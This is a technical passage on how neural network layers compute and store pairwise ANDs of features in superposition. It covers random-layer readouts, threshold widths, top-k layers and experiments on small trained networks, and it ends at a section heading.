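Hänni and colleagues show that a layer with random Gaussian weights and no bias makes every pairwise AND readable without training. The readout for "A and B" adds the activations of units whose weights from A and B have the same sign and subtracts the activations of those whose weights have opposite signs.

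Suppose that the two weights have sizes 0.8 and 0.5. Each of the four combinations of signs is equally common.

| Signs of the weights from A and B | In the readout | Output if A and B are active | Output if only A is active |
|---|---|---|---|
| + + | added | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| − − | added | 0 | 0 |
| + − | subtracted | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| − + | subtracted | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 1.0 | 0 |

The ReLU is necessary because without it the first column of outputs would be 1.3, −1.3, 0.3 and −0.3, and the total would again be 0.

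If the readout is scaled so that a true AND gives 1, a direct calculation for 10,000 units and two active features gives a typical error of about 0.04. The largest error among 5 billion readings would be about 0.27, so a threshold of 1/2 would still separate true ANDs from false ones.

The random layer also works on overlapping input codes. For a fixed number of active features, its errors are of order 1/√n up to logarithmic factors, even if the number of features is any fixed power of n. So some layer can be narrower than √m, whether or not the subset construction can be. The subset construction treats interference between codes as noise, while the random layer's readout uses the sign of each code's actual effect on each unit, which already includes the overlaps.

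If the number of active features varies, one scaling of the readout cannot suit every input, because the response to a true AND gets weaker as more other features become active. Hänni and colleagues therefore first bring all activation vectors to about the same length, which increases the number of layers from one to three.

### Why the counting limit does not apply

The universal layer makes 5 billion ANDs readable, although the counting argument limits a layer of 10,000 units with one-bit weights to about 3.1 million chosen ANDs. The two figures are compatible because the counting argument applies to layers whose weights must record which ANDs were chosen. The universal layer computes the AND of every pair, so there is only one possible list and the weights don't have to record it.

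The width also doesn't count the readout weights. In the subset example, each AND has a readout with about 36 nonzero weights, so all the readouts together have about 180 billion. A simple rule generates these weights from the layer's own weights, so they contain no extra information, but a network that used every AND would still need to store them.

A next layer of 10,000 units can read only 10,000 of the ANDs directly, and recording which ones takes about 32 bits each, or 320,000 bits in total. To get more results than units, a designer has to write them into overlapping codes. The weights between the two layers then have to specify the whole list of chosen ANDs, so the counting limit applies again.

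The same distinction affects how much units are reused. Each unit in the subset example reads about 6,000 features and so contributes to 18 million ANDs. For chosen ANDs with 13-unit codes, the counting limit was about 4,000 per unit. A later readout could extract any of the 18 million ANDs, but most of them would never influence anything.

Hänni and colleagues conclude from this that recovering a property from a network's activations with a simple readout does not show that the network uses that property. They suggest that this could explain why Marks (2024) was able to read arbitrary exclusive-ORs of features from language models.

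### One threshold for each AND

Li and colleagues find exact widths for an even simpler arrangement, which has no hidden layer between the stored vector and the readout. Each of the m features has a random code of n independent Gaussian entries, and s randomly chosen features are active. Each AND has its own threshold unit, which adds the readings of its two features and compares the sum with a threshold. The width n again counts only the entries of the stored vector, not these threshold units.

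An active feature reads 1 and an absent one reads 0, each with an error of typical size σ = √(s/n). Without errors, the two readings for a pair would sum to 0, 1 or 2, and a threshold of 3/2 would pick out the true ANDs. The vector must be wide enough that the errors don't push sums across this threshold.

"Harmless" can mean that the expected number of wrong outputs tends to zero, or that the probability of having no wrong outputs tends to one. The first condition implies the second, because the probability of at least one wrong output is at most the expected number of wrong outputs. The reverse fails if errors are rare but come in batches so large that the expected number does not tend to zero.

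### Errors that come in batches

All the ANDs use the same m readings, so one bad reading affects every AND that contains that feature. In a vector with 10,000 units that stores a million features, with 100 active at once, the typical reading error σ is 0.1. If feature A is active and reads exactly 1, an absent feature causes a false AND with A only if it reads above 0.5, which is five times the typical error. On average, only 0.3 of the million features read that high.

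If A reads 1.3, each of the roughly 23,000 absent features that read above 0.2 causes a false AND with A. Only about 1 in 740 active features reads this high, so most active features cause almost no errors, and the few that read high account for most of the expected errors.

We can derive both required widths from the largest of many random errors. The largest of N independent normal errors with standard deviation σ is about σ√(2 ln N). Let u = √(2 ln s) and v = √(2 ln m), where m is much larger than s. The highest reading is then about 1 + σu among active features and about σv among absent ones.

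With a threshold of 3/2, the highest score of a false AND has to stay below the threshold. The worst case combines the highest active reading with the highest absent one, for a score of 1 + σ(u + v). Avoiding all errors therefore requires

n > 4s(u + v)².

The expected number of errors depends only on each AND's own chance of being wrong, so it would be the same if the ANDs failed independently. About sm pairs have one active and one absent feature, and the error in each sum has size σ√2. The largest of sm independent errors of this size would be about σ√(2(u² + v²)), so the expected number tends to zero only if

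n > 8s(u² + v²).

The second width is larger than the first unless u and v are equal, because 2(u² + v²) exceeds (u + v)² by (u − v)². It approaches twice the first width if the number of features grows much faster than the number of active features.

Li and colleagues describe the difference geometrically, treating each pair as a point whose coordinates are the error in the active reading and the error in the absent one. If the pairs were independent, the most extreme points would lie roughly along the edge of a disc. Because the pairs share readings, the points form a grid that fills a rectangle inside the disc. The threshold is a diagonal line that only has to clear the rectangle's corner to avoid all errors.

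The two criteria can require different widths only if some ANDs share a feature. When each active feature has its own separate set of partners, avoiding all errors requires less width than the other criterion only once each set is larger than the number of active features.

### Computing compared with recovering

A threshold of 3/2 is not the best choice. There are far more absent features than active ones, so the largest errors push false ANDs upwards, and the threshold should be higher. It has to lie above 1 + σ(u + v), the highest score of a false AND, and below 2 − 2σu, the score of the two lowest active readings. There is room for it only if

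n > s(3u + v)².

To recover single features, the threshold only has to separate the highest absent reading, σv, from the lowest active one, 1 − σu. That requires

n > s(u + v)².

The width for the AND must therefore allow for three extreme active readings, while the width for recovery must allow for only one. If m = s⁴, then v = 2u, and the widths are 50 s ln s for the AND and 18 s ln s for recovery. The table gives the other cases from the same formulas.

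| Task and criterion | Halfway threshold, m = s⁴ | Best threshold, m = s⁴ | Best threshold, m far larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every AND, expected errors tend to zero | 80 s ln s | 53 s ln s | 4 s ln m |
| Every AND, no errors | 72 s ln s | 50 s ln s | 2 s ln m |
| Every feature, either criterion | 32 s ln s | 18 s ln s | 2 s ln m |

The ratio of the width needed for ANDs to the width needed for recovery is 4 when ln m and ln s are nearly equal and 2.8 when m = s⁴. It approaches 1 very slowly as m grows much faster than s. With ten active features, the ratio is 2.5 for a million features and still about 2 for 10¹⁵. In layers of realistic size, reading ANDs directly therefore requires roughly two to four times the width needed to read features.

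For 10,000 units and a million features, the formulas give a limit of about 140 active features for recovery and 53 for the universal AND. These are leading-order estimates, so the real limits will differ somewhat.

The extra width is needed because one threshold has to handle a sum of two noisy readings. A network could instead recover each feature with its own threshold unit, which gives an exact 0 or 1, and then take ANDs of the results. This would need only the width required for recovery, but it would take a unit for every feature, which gives up the sharing that made the stored vector compact.

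Other functions need different widths. For the OR of every pair, the threshold has to separate two absent features from one active and one absent feature, which takes a width of s(u + 3v)², or 98 s ln s when m = s⁴. When m is far larger, OR needs nine times the width of AND, because its hardest cases contain more absent features, which have the largest errors.

The choice of threshold matters more if we fix the width and ask how many features fit. When m is far larger than s, the best threshold allows m to reach about e^(n/(2s)) for both recovery and AND. A threshold of 3/2 limits the universal AND to about the fourth root of that number.

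Li and colleagues also prove that no readout based only on a pair's own two codes can do better on the expected number of errors, even with different weights for each pair. They prove that no single choice of weights and threshold shared by all the ANDs can do better at avoiding all errors, even if it is made after seeing the readings. Whether separate weights for each pair could do better at avoiding all errors remains open.

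### Simulations with a trillion features

Li and colleagues tested these predictions with 1,024 active features out of 1,024⁴, or about 1.1 trillion. No computer could store that many codes of this width, but success depends only on the active readings and the few most extreme absent ones, so they drew these directly from their exact distribution. They drew 4,096 random cases for each width and calculated the expected number of errors separately. The results below use a near-optimal threshold.

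| Width | Cases without errors | Expected wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 164,032 | 0% | 2.5 million |
| 273,387 | 15% | 427 |
| 328,064 | 83% | 6.7 |
| 369,072 | 97% | 0.33 |
| 410,081 | 99.8% | 0.018 |

The formula 50 s ln s gives about 355,000, which is within the range where most cases succeed. At a width of 164,032, where no case had every AND right, the single features were still recovered correctly in 99% of cases. At a width of 369,072, a threshold of 3/2 succeeded in only 2 of the 4,096 cases.

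The average error rate does not show these differences. 85% of cases contained a wrong output at a width of 273,387, but the expected share of wrong outputs was only 7 × 10⁻²² because there are about 6 × 10²³ ANDs. Almost all the ANDs involve two absent features and are easy to get right. The share of wrong outputs tends to zero whenever n grows faster than s, however many features there are.

Errors also came in batches in the simulations. With a threshold of 3/2 and a width of about 505,000, 96% of cases had no errors, although the expected number was 2.3, so the cases that failed averaged about 53 wrong outputs each. In a deliberately extreme test with 1,024⁶⁴ features, all 4,096 cases were correct at a width where the expected number of errors was 2.8 × 10¹⁹, so estimating that number from those cases would have given zero.

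### Harder inputs and other codes

These widths apply when the active features are chosen at random, independently of the codes. Li and colleagues show that if someone can choose the active features after seeing the codes, a threshold of 3/2 needs a width of order s² log m when ln m is much larger than ln s. Linear readouts of single features that must work on every input need an extra factor of s for the same reason.

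Any other activity in the activation vector also adds noise. If the features being read account for only a quarter of the active directions and the rest come from an independent random code, all the required widths quadruple. The number of possible features in that other code doesn't affect the widths, because no readout has to detect them. The best threshold also rises, so a designer who ignores the other activity will set it too low.

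Passing the ANDs to another layer takes more width than reading them. If s features are active, s(s − 1)/2 ANDs are true, and a shared vector that stores all of them needs a width of order s² log m. With ten active features out of a million, 45 ANDs are true. For the expected number of errors to vanish in both readings, the leading-order formulas give a width of about 1,500 for reading the ANDs from the first vector and about 4,600 for reading them back from a second.

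The codes in a trained network are unlikely to be independent Gaussians. For the threshold of 3/2, Li and colleagues prove that the leading term in one AND's chance of error is the same for many other random codes. These include codes whose entries are mostly zero, as long as the number of nonzero entries per code grows faster than log m. The width needed to avoid all errors depends on how the readings vary together, and nobody has extended that result to non-Gaussian codes, correlated codes or codes that a network learns.

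## What changes when only the k largest units stay on

The networks that compute ANDs on shared units compare each unit with a fixed threshold, whereas a top-k layer compares the units with each other. *Formation of cell assemblies with iterative winners-take-all computation and excitation-inhibition balance* (2021) describes the top-k rule as one threshold shared by the whole layer. This threshold adjusts to each input so that exactly k units exceed it.

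### A threshold that follows the background

We can see what the moving threshold does in a layer that computes chosen ANDs but is built like a Willshaw memory. The layer has 10,000 input units, 10,000 output units and 100,000 features, each with a random code of ten input units. It computes 53,000 ANDs, each with a random code of ten output units. The weight from an input unit to an output unit is 1 if some chosen AND has the output unit in its code and the input unit in the code of one of its two features, and 0 otherwise. Each AND sets 20 × 10 = 200 weights to 1, so about 10% of the weights are 1. The figures for this layer are direct estimates that treat unrelated weights as independent, and do not come from a published theorem.

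Each output unit adds up its weights from the input units that are on. The table gives the average sums.

| Output unit | Two features active | Ten features active |
|---|---|---|
| In the code of a true AND | 20 | 28 |
| In the code of an AND with one active feature | 11 | 19 |
| In neither | 2 | 10 |

The eight extra features turn on 80 more input units, and every output unit connects to about eight of these by chance, so all three averages rise by 8. A fixed threshold of 24 would work well with ten active features but would miss every AND when only two are active. A fixed threshold of 20 catches the true ANDs in both cases, except that the sums for the 1% or so of pairs whose codes share a unit can fall one short of 20. With ten active features, this threshold also turns on about 60 wrong units. The shift does not affect a top-k rule, because adding the same amount to every sum does not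 change which sums are the largest.

The top-k rule removes only the interference shared by all units. The sums still vary by about 3 from one unit to the next. If ten ANDs are true, 100 output units should be on. A top-100 rule keeps about 94 of them on, along with about six wrong units.

Multiplying every sum by the same positive number does not change the winners either. Dasgupta and Tosh (2020), in *Expressivity of expand-and-sparsify representations*, point out that if the winners are set to 1, an input's code contains no information about its overall strength. A layer that passes on the winners' actual sums keeps this information, but it also passes on the background. A unit for a true AND would pass on 20 in one case and 28 in the other, and the next layer would have to handle the difference.

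### Inputs that make no AND true

A memory that recalls patterns of k units always has k correct units to turn on. In a layer that computes ANDs, the number of correct units depends on how many ANDs are true. Often none are, but a top-k rule still turns on k units.

The earlier layer with 14 units and four ANDs shows the problem. Each AND has a channel of four units, so suppose that k = 4. If features A and D are active, no AND on the list is true. Units 4 and 8 each get input from both features, and the other twelve get input from one. The rule turns on units 4 and 8, then has to pick two of the other twelve, which are tied. With probability 18%, both picks are in the same channel, which then has three of its four units on. The AND for that channel is false but gets a value of 3/4, which is enough for the thresholding step of Adler and Shavit to turn it into a 1. If no feature is active,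 the layer turns on four units at random.

In the layer with 53,000 ANDs, ten active features belong to about ten listed ANDs whose other feature is absent. If no listed AND is true, these ANDs have the highest sums, and about half of their output units are among the 100 that stay on. A readout that accepts eight units out of ten would then report roughly one false AND per input.

The remedy is to add a fixed threshold, so that a unit turns on only if it exceeds the threshold and is among the k largest. The layer then turns on at most k units instead of exactly k. In the 14-unit layer, a threshold of 3/2 leaves only units 4 and 8 on, and the readout for every AND is 1/4.

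A designer can also build the fixed threshold into a pure top-k layer by adding k units whose input is always 3/2. If 30 ordinary units exceed 3/2, they fill 30 of the k places and constant units fill the rest. With k = 100, the extra units enlarge a layer of 10,000 units by 1%. So a top-k layer can represent "none of these is true", but only if it has biases or constant inputs to compare the sums with.

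When both rules apply, the fixed threshold determines which ANDs are true. The top-k rule has an effect only if more than k units exceed the threshold.

### Room for the outputs

With k = 100 and ten-unit codes that don't overlap, a layer has room for ten active features. If the codes stand for the ANDs of all pairs of features instead, s active features make s(s − 1)/2 ANDs true, so five active features are enough to fill the layer.

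| Active features | True ANDs | Units for the ANDs | Units for the ANDs and the features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 30 | 60 |
| 4 | 6 | 60 | 100 |
| 5 | 10 | 100 | 150 |
| 6 | 15 | 150 | 210 |
| 10 | 45 | 450 | 550 |

Five active features fill the output layer. If the layer also has to pass on the original features, the limit is four. In general, the limit is about √(2k/a) active features instead of k/a, where *a* is the number of units in a code.

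Shortening the codes hardly helps. With 100,000 features there are 5 billion possible ANDs, and each false one is read as true with probability (k/n)^a when the layer is full. That would produce about 50 false outputs per input with four-unit codes and about 0.5 with five-unit codes. Five-unit codes leave room for 20 true ANDs, which is enough for the 15 pairs formed by six active features but not the 21 formed by seven.

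The cost of computing every AND also follows from the formula for storing features in a top-k layer, k = s · ln m / ln(n/k). There are about m²/2 possible ANDs, so each needs a code about twice as long as a feature's. With s(s − 1)/2 of them true at once, the number of active units has to be

k = s(s − 1) · ln m / ln(n/k).

This is s − 1 times the number needed to store the features. Like the earlier formula, it is a direct calculation for random codes and typical inputs.

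The computation can also need more active units than k allows. In the universal AND layer described earlier, where each of 10,000 units reads a random 6% of the features, two active features turn on about 36 units, well within a limit of 100. Ten active features turn on about 1,180. About 190 of these read three or more active features and so have the largest sums, which means a top-100 rule would keep only units from this group. It would turn off all the units that read exactly one active pair, which give the cleanest evidence for an AND.

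Some networks divide the layer into blocks and keep one winner in each, as the clustered memory in *A Comparative Study of Sparse Associative Memories* does. This leaves less room for several codes at once. If there are 100 blocks and ten active features, each using one unit in each of ten random blocks, then about 35 of the 100 units lose to another active feature's unit in the same block. About 35 other blocks contain no active feature's unit. A competition across the whole layer would keep nearly all 100 units.

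Computing only a chosen list of ANDs relaxes the budget, because only the true ANDs on the list need places. The list of 53,000 contains about one in 94,000 of the possible pairs. If the list is unrelated to which features occur together, ten active features make a listed AND true only about once in 2,100 inputs. A useful list would favour pairs that occur together, so more of its ANDs would be true at once. If ten active features each take part in two true ANDs on average, there are 10 × 2 / 2 = 10 true ANDs, which fill the available places.

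A designer could guarantee that no input with up to ten active features overfills the layer by allowing each feature in at most two of the listed ANDs. However, that would limit the list to 100,000 ANDs, as many as there are features. With a longer list, the designer has to rely on such inputs rarely overfilling the layer.

### Reading ANDs from units that are on or off

Writing ANDs into a top-k layer uses up places, but they can be read from one without using any more. Suppose again that a unit is on if at least one active feature uses it, and that the readout counts a feature as present if all ten of its units are on. The readout for "A and B" requires all of A's units and all of B's units to be on, usually 20 in total, so it counts the AND as present exactly when it would count both A and B as present. The AND can therefore be wrong only if the reading of A or the reading of B is wrong.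 On any input for which the layer reads all m features correctly, it also reads all m(m − 1)/2 ANDs correctly.

In the graded codes analysed by Li and colleagues, by contrast, an active feature with a high reading can make up for an absent one. Units that are either on or off cannot compensate this way, because A's ten units add at most 10 to the sum.

The probability of at least one wrong output therefore does not increase, although wrong outputs still occur in batches, as they do with graded codes.

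The argument fails if the readout tolerates missing units. Suppose a feature counts as present when eight of its ten units are on, and an AND of two features when 16 of their 20 are on. If A is present, an absent feature C needs only six units on to produce a false "A and C", because A supplies the other ten. With 100 of 10,000 units on, an absent feature has at least six units on with probability 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, about 45,000 times the probability of at least eight. The number of features the layer can hold before it averages one false positive per input is therefore about 2 × 10¹⁴ for reading single features, but only 5 × 10⁹ for computing ANDs with A.

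Requiring 18 of the 20 units removes this problem, since C again needs eight units. But the AND then tolerates only two missing units in total, instead of two for each feature. If an eleventh feature becomes active and the layer drops the excess units at random, this readout detects a true AND about 75% of the time, compared with about 95% for a single feature. The separation between reading and computing is therefore exact only while the layer stays within its budget. All these figures are direct calculations for random codes.

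### Unit reuse in a layer of 10,000 units

The list of 53,000 ANDs gives a unit reuse of 53, since each AND has ten output units. With a fixed threshold of 20, about 60 wrong units come on when ten features are active. They do little harm if the readout for an AND requires all ten of its units, since by the same estimate a false AND then appears on fewer than 1% of inputs. But they take up places, so with k = 100, about three true ANDs fit beside them. If more are true, the top-k rule drops the units with the lowest sums, most of which are wrong.

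The layer can hold far more ANDs if at most two features are active. Suppose each feature has a code of seven units, so a pair turns on 14, and each AND has a code of 13. Filling half the weights, as in the Willshaw memory, allows about 380,000 ANDs, and each output unit belongs to about 495 of them. An output unit comes on if it has connections to all 14 active input units. About three wrong units meet this condition on a typical input, but a false AND would need all 13 of its units to be on, which almost never happens. Lowering the threshold to 13 also covers the 0.5% of pairs whose codes share a unit, but raises the number of wrong units to about 20.

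The estimate of 380,000 ANDs is much higher than the roughly 2,400 estimated earlier for Adler and Shavit's network at the same width, for the same reason that a Willshaw memory can be fuller than that network. But Adler and Shavit prove that their construction works for every list and every allowed input, while the higher estimate is for random lists, in which each feature belongs to about eight ANDs. If two active features belonged to 100 ANDs each, they would turn on more than 150 wrong units, all with the maximum sum, and a top-100 rule could not separate these from the correct ones.

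The table lists these values beside those for storage. The ceilings come from counting distinguishable states or settings of one-bit weights, and no arrangement of codes can exceed them without errors. The last column gives calculated values for particular designs, most of which allow occasional errors.

| | Order of the reuse | Ceiling | Reached by a design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity storage, ten active features | (a/n) · (n/k)^(k/s) | 7 × 10²¹ | 10¹⁷ |
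| Activity storage, 25 active features | Same formula | – | 40,000 |
| Activity storage, 50 active features | Same formula | – | 2 |
| Weight storage, about one wrong unit per recall | n/log n | 930 | 530 |
| Weight storage, 99% of recalls exact | n/log n | 930 | 325 |
| Chosen ANDs, two active features, Adler and Shavit | At most n, with n/log n proved | 4,000 | 3 |
| Chosen ANDs, two active features, Willshaw-style weights | At most n | 4,000 | 495 |
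| Chosen ANDs, ten active features, Willshaw-style weights | At most n | 3,100 | 53 |

The formula for activity storage applies to on-off codes with k = 100. For chosen ANDs, the order-n figure assumes codes of about log n units, and the ceiling is 4,000 for output codes of 13 units and 3,100 for output codes of ten.

The memory recalls one pattern at a time, so it compares most closely with ANDs when only two features are active. The two designs then reuse their units almost equally, 530 and 495 times, because both turn on half of the weights and in both a wrong unit can cause an error only if it is connected to every active input unit. With ten active features, the other eight add background to every sum. Keeping that background low means leaving most of the weights off, which cuts the reuse to about a tenth.

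### Theorems about computing with k winners

Theorists have studied computation with top-k rules since at least 2000, mostly to find out whether such networks can compute a given function. Maass (2000), in *On the Computational Power of Winner-Take-All*, shows that competition is a powerful operation by proving that any feedforward network of fixed-threshold units needs at least n(n − 1)/2 + n units to find the largest of n numbers. For 10,000 numbers, that is about 50 million units. The proof requires the network to be correct for all real inputs, including those that are almost tied.

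Maass also proves that one top-k operation on weighted sums can replace an entire two-layer network of threshold units with a single output. Suppose the network's output comes on when at least h of its N hidden units are on. The replacement has one sum for each hidden unit, plus a reference sum. Its weights make the reference at least as large as a given sum exactly when the corresponding hidden unit would be on. The output therefore comes on when the reference is at least as large as at least h of the other sums, which means that it is among the N − h + 1 largest. The construction works for all inputs except a set of measure zero and needs only positive weights.

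This method can therefore compute any boolean function, including any AND. But the only output is whether the reference unit wins. To compute several outputs, Maass duplicates the whole network. A thousand ANDs would take a thousand separate competitions, so the theorem doesn't show how many ANDs could share one competition.

A second group of theorems concerns assemblies, which are sets of neurons that fire together and stand for a concept or memory. *Random Projection in the Brain and Computation with Assemblies of Neurons* (Papadimitriou and Vempala, 2019) studies a model in which the k neurons with the largest input fire at each step, and connections between neurons that fire in succession grow stronger. When an assembly in one brain area fires repeatedly, it creates a new assembly in another area. The paper proves that a system of such operations can, with high probability, simulate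 any computation that needs at most order √n memory cells, although an outside program has to decide which operation comes next.

This computation needs very little sharing of units. Each assembly has k = γ√n neurons for some constant γ, and each area holds at most order √n assemblies. Unit reuse is therefore of order √n · γ√n / n = γ, which does not grow with the width. A 10,000-unit area with γ = 1 would have about 100 assemblies of 100 neurons, and each neuron would belong to one assembly on average. The proof also assumes that each new assembly is a random set and that two assemblies interfere only if their overlap exceeds a fixed limit.

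Papadimitriou and Vempala also show that if two inputs share a fraction α of their active units, then after a random projection and a top-k rule their codes share a fraction of about (k/n)^((1−α)/(1+α)), apart from a logarithmic factor. With k = 100 and n = 10,000, inputs that share half of their units get codes that share about 22%, compared with 1% for unrelated codes. A top-k layer with random weights therefore gives similar inputs similar codes, and capacity estimates that assume independent codes are too optimistic for such inputs. Papadimitriou and Vempala list as an open problem how many assemblies an area can hold if large overlaps must stay large and small ones small.

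Later work extends what assemblies can compute. *Brain Computation by Assemblies of Neurons* (Papadimitriou, Vempala and colleagues, 2020) shows that the operations can in principle carry out arbitrary computations under certain assumptions, and proposes how they might produce sentences. *Computation with Sequences of Assemblies in a Model of the Brain* (Dabagia, Papadimitriou and Vempala, 2024) shows that assemblies can memorize sequences and learn any finite state machine. Both papers again show which computations are possible, but do not bound how many computed results can share a neuron.

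Dasgupta and Tosh study a layer that multiplies its input by random weights and sets the k largest results to 1 and the rest to 0. The layer is modeled on the fly's sense of smell, in which about 50 types of receptor feed roughly 2,000 neurons and inhibition silences all but the most active 5%. They prove that a linear readout of this layer can approximate any function that changes at a limited rate. The readout gives each unit a weight equal to the function's average over the inputs that turn the unit on, and averages the weights of the k active units. This works because the inputs that turn on a given unit are all close together.

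The same random layer serves every such function, since the error depends only on how far apart those inputs are. The universal AND is similar in that one layer makes all results readable and only the readouts differ. But the width needed grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions, d. The error bound shrinks as (k/n)^(1/(d−1)), so halving it at fixed k takes 2^(d−1) times as many units, or about 6 × 10¹⁴ times for 50 dimensions. Asghari, Ram and Sinha (2026), in *On Learning Expand-and-Sparsify Representations*, still describe exponential width as the main practical obstacle in this theory, and they train the weights instead. The theory also describes expanding a few inputs into many units, which is the opposite of superposition.

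Dasgupta and Tosh also find a case in which the top-k rule leaves most units unused. If the inputs all lie on a circle inside a d-dimensional space and k = 1, only about n^(1/(d−1)) of the n units ever come on. With 10,000 units and five dimensions, that is about ten units, and the rest are never used. They compare this with a rule that gives each unit its own fixed threshold, chosen so that the unit comes on for a fraction k/n of inputs. This rule uses every unit, and the error depends on the dimension of the curve or surface that contains the inputs instead of on d. Because the number of active units is k only on average, such a layer can also have no active units when no AND is true.

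There appears to be no published theorem on how many chosen ANDs a top-k layer can compute on shared units. The counting argument gives an upper bound for any activation function, and Adler and Shavit's construction gives a proven lower bound for ReLU layers. The figures of 495 and 53 codes per unit lie between these bounds, but they rely on an independence approximation that nobody has proved for top-k layers.

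## Whether trained networks compute on shared units

The AND networks described so far have hand-set or random weights. Training might not find such weights. A trained network can also do well without sharing any units, even on a task designed to require sharing. This possibility led to a dispute over a small network that appeared to compute twice as many functions as it had units.

### 100 functions with 50 units

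In 2025, Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 ReLU units on inputs with 100 features. On each input, most features were 0 and the rest had random values between −1 and 1. A fixed random matrix mapped the features to a vector with 1,000 entries. The units took this vector as input and added their outputs to it, and the same matrix then read out one number per feature. The target for a feature with value x was x + ReLU(x). Since the vector already contained x, the units seemingly only had to add ReLU(x) for each of the 100 features.

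With one unit per feature, the network could compute 50 of the 100 ReLUs exactly and ignore the other 50. An ignored ReLU has a mean squared error of 1/6, so this naive solution averages 1/12, or 0.0833, per active feature. The trained network had a lower error on sparse inputs, which suggested that its units were computing several ReLUs each.

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2025), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to the x that the vector already contained. The 100 random directions typically overlap by about 0.03, which causes interference in the readout. The units also had to cancel this interference to reach the target, so their task was ReLU(x) + Mx, where the matrix M mixes the other features into each label.

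Bhagat and colleagues trained a simpler network directly on these labels, which let them change M. With M set to zero, the network no longer beat the naive solution on sparse inputs. A random M worked about as well as the original, and the loss fell as the entries of M grew to about 0.03. When they took a network trained on mixed labels and continued training it on clean ones, its loss immediately returned to the naive level. So the mixing did not just help training find a shared solution that also worked on clean labels.

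If only one feature is active and its value is positive, a ReLU network without biases multiplies that value by one column of a fixed 100 × 100 matrix. The matrix has rank at most 50 because everything passes through 50 units. With clean labels, the ideal matrix is the identity, and any matrix of this rank differs from it by a total squared error of at least 50. The naive solution already reaches this minimum by ignoring 50 features, so sharing units cannot reduce the squared error on these inputs.

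With mixed labels, the ideal matrix is the identity plus M, which amplifies some directions and shrinks others. The network can keep the 50 most amplified directions and drop the weakest. If M is symmetric with entries of about 0.03, the minimum error falls from 50 to about 28. Ignoring the mixing term on negative inputs adds about 10 to the error, which is still well below 50. The trained units read and wrote mostly within the 50 directions that M amplifies.

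The explanation is incomplete. Bhagat and colleagues also built weights by factorizing M, without training, and these beat the naive solution but did not match the trained network.

### Training on fourth powers

In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) kept the 100 features and 50 units but removed the path that carried x past the units, so the labels were clean. They also replaced the squared error with the fourth power of the error, the L4 loss. One error of 1 adds as much to the squared loss as 100 errors of 0.1, and as much to the L4 loss as 10,000 of them. Shared units cause many small errors, whereas ignoring a feature causes a large one, so L4 favours sharing.

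Each feature was active on 2% of inputs, so two were active on average. The network learned half the features and ignored the rest when trained on squared error, but learned all 100 about equally well when trained on L4 loss. The naive solution had 28 times the L4 loss of the L4-trained network, a stronger baseline that adds a constant to the outputs of the ignored features had 26 times, and a random network had 56 times. Training with every other exponent tested above 2, from 2.5 to 8, also spread the error evenly.

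In the L4 network, each feature has large positive weights (0.34 on average) to five to seven units, which make up its code, and small negative weights to the others. Each unit belongs to 10 to 12 codes (10.9 on average), a direct measurement of unit reuse in a trained network.

To check that the codes identify the features, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved the activations produced by one feature to the units of another feature's code. The second feature's output was then the largest in every pair of codes of equal length. Shi and colleagues reserve the strongest claims about a feature for this kind of evidence, which comes from intervening on the feature and measuring the effect on the output.

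The network's outputs are consistently too small, rising by only 0.81 for each unit of input. The floor on interference explains this almost exactly. For 100 features and 50 units, the average squared interference is at least 1/99 of the squared signal. If a feature with value 1 produces an output of g and spreads its interference evenly over the other 99 outputs, the L4 loss is

(1 − g)⁴ + g⁴/99.

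This is smallest at g = 0.82. A smaller g would lose too much of the signal, and a larger one would cause too much interference.

Borobia and colleagues compared the two losses in a separate set of 400 small networks. The codes learned with L4 had 1.0002 times the minimum interference, while those learned with squared error had 19 to 32 times the minimum. However, random codes come about as close to the minimum as the L4 codes, and even a code that gives two features the same direction can reach it, so reaching the minimum is not evidence of a clever arrangement.

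They also measured how many features can be active before a linear readout with a threshold must fail on some input. For L4 networks, this number grew with width and reached about 10.5 at 400 units. Their advantage over untrained codes shrank from 42% to 18% over the same widths, so training may matter less in wide layers.

### Swapping in hand-made codes

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim next tested whether it matters which units the network assigns to each feature. They described the whole network with a list of codes and three numbers: a weight for units in a feature's code, a weight for units outside it, and a scale for the output. The output weights were a scaled pseudoinverse of the input weights, the standard linear approximation to an inverse. They then replaced the learned codes with artificial ones of five units each.

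| Codes used with the three numbers | L4 loss relative to the trained network |
|---|---|
| Learned codes | 1.13 |
| Equal reuse of all units, overlaps reduced | 1.12 |
| Random, overlaps reduced | 1.36 |
| Equal reuse of all units | 1.67 |
| Random | 1.90 |

To reduce the overlaps, they made 800,000 attempts to swap units between codes and kept a swap only if the sum of squared overlaps did not rise. The best artificial codes, in which every unit belongs to exactly ten codes, did as well as the learned ones. The choice of units therefore matters little if the overlaps are small and even. The remaining 12% or so comes from the individual weights. Units that belong to more codes tend to have smaller weights, but this accounts for only about two thirds of the variation.

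This is good evidence that training can produce shared units that contribute to the output, but the task is close to just storing features. Each output depends on one feature, and the network only has to remove negative values, whereas an AND depends on two. The counting limit on chosen ANDs also does not apply, because the 100 functions are fixed in advance.

The network is also far from the limit for identifying active features. Two active features turn on about ten of the 50 units. All of an absent feature's units are then on by chance about once in 5,000 cases, by the estimate for on-off codes, so the layer could have codes for a few thousand features if it only had to report which were present. Reproducing the features' values is harder. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also trained a network with 1,000 features and 500 units, but it too has two features per unit, so it does not show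 how many more would fit.

### A learned Bloom filter

Gibson (2026), in *neural networks learn bloom filters*, trained a network to report which features are present. The features are tokens from a vocabulary with many more tokens than the input vector has dimensions. The input is a weighted sum of the codes of k tokens, and the network has to assign equal probability to these tokens and almost none to the rest. Here k is the number of tokens in the input, and the layer uses ReLU rather than top-k.

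Training produced essentially the on-off codes assumed earlier for activity storage in a top-k layer, in which each token either uses a unit or does not. The hidden layer evens out the different strengths of the active units, leaving roughly the set of units that at least one token uses. A token gets a high probability if all its units are in this set.

The network also makes the errors expected of such codes. Occasionally the active tokens together turn on every unit in an absent token's code, and the network then gives that token about the same probability as the active ones. Absent tokens with one unit missing get a much lower probability. Overlap between the active tokens' codes makes these errors less likely, because the tokens then turn on fewer units in total and are less likely to cover another code.

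Each unit computes an OR of the tokens that use it, but the output only indicates which tokens were in the input. The experiment therefore supports the estimates for storage more than those for computation. Gibson notes that the explanation of the trained weights is incomplete and that there is no evidence that large language models use Bloom filters.

### Learned circuits for every AND

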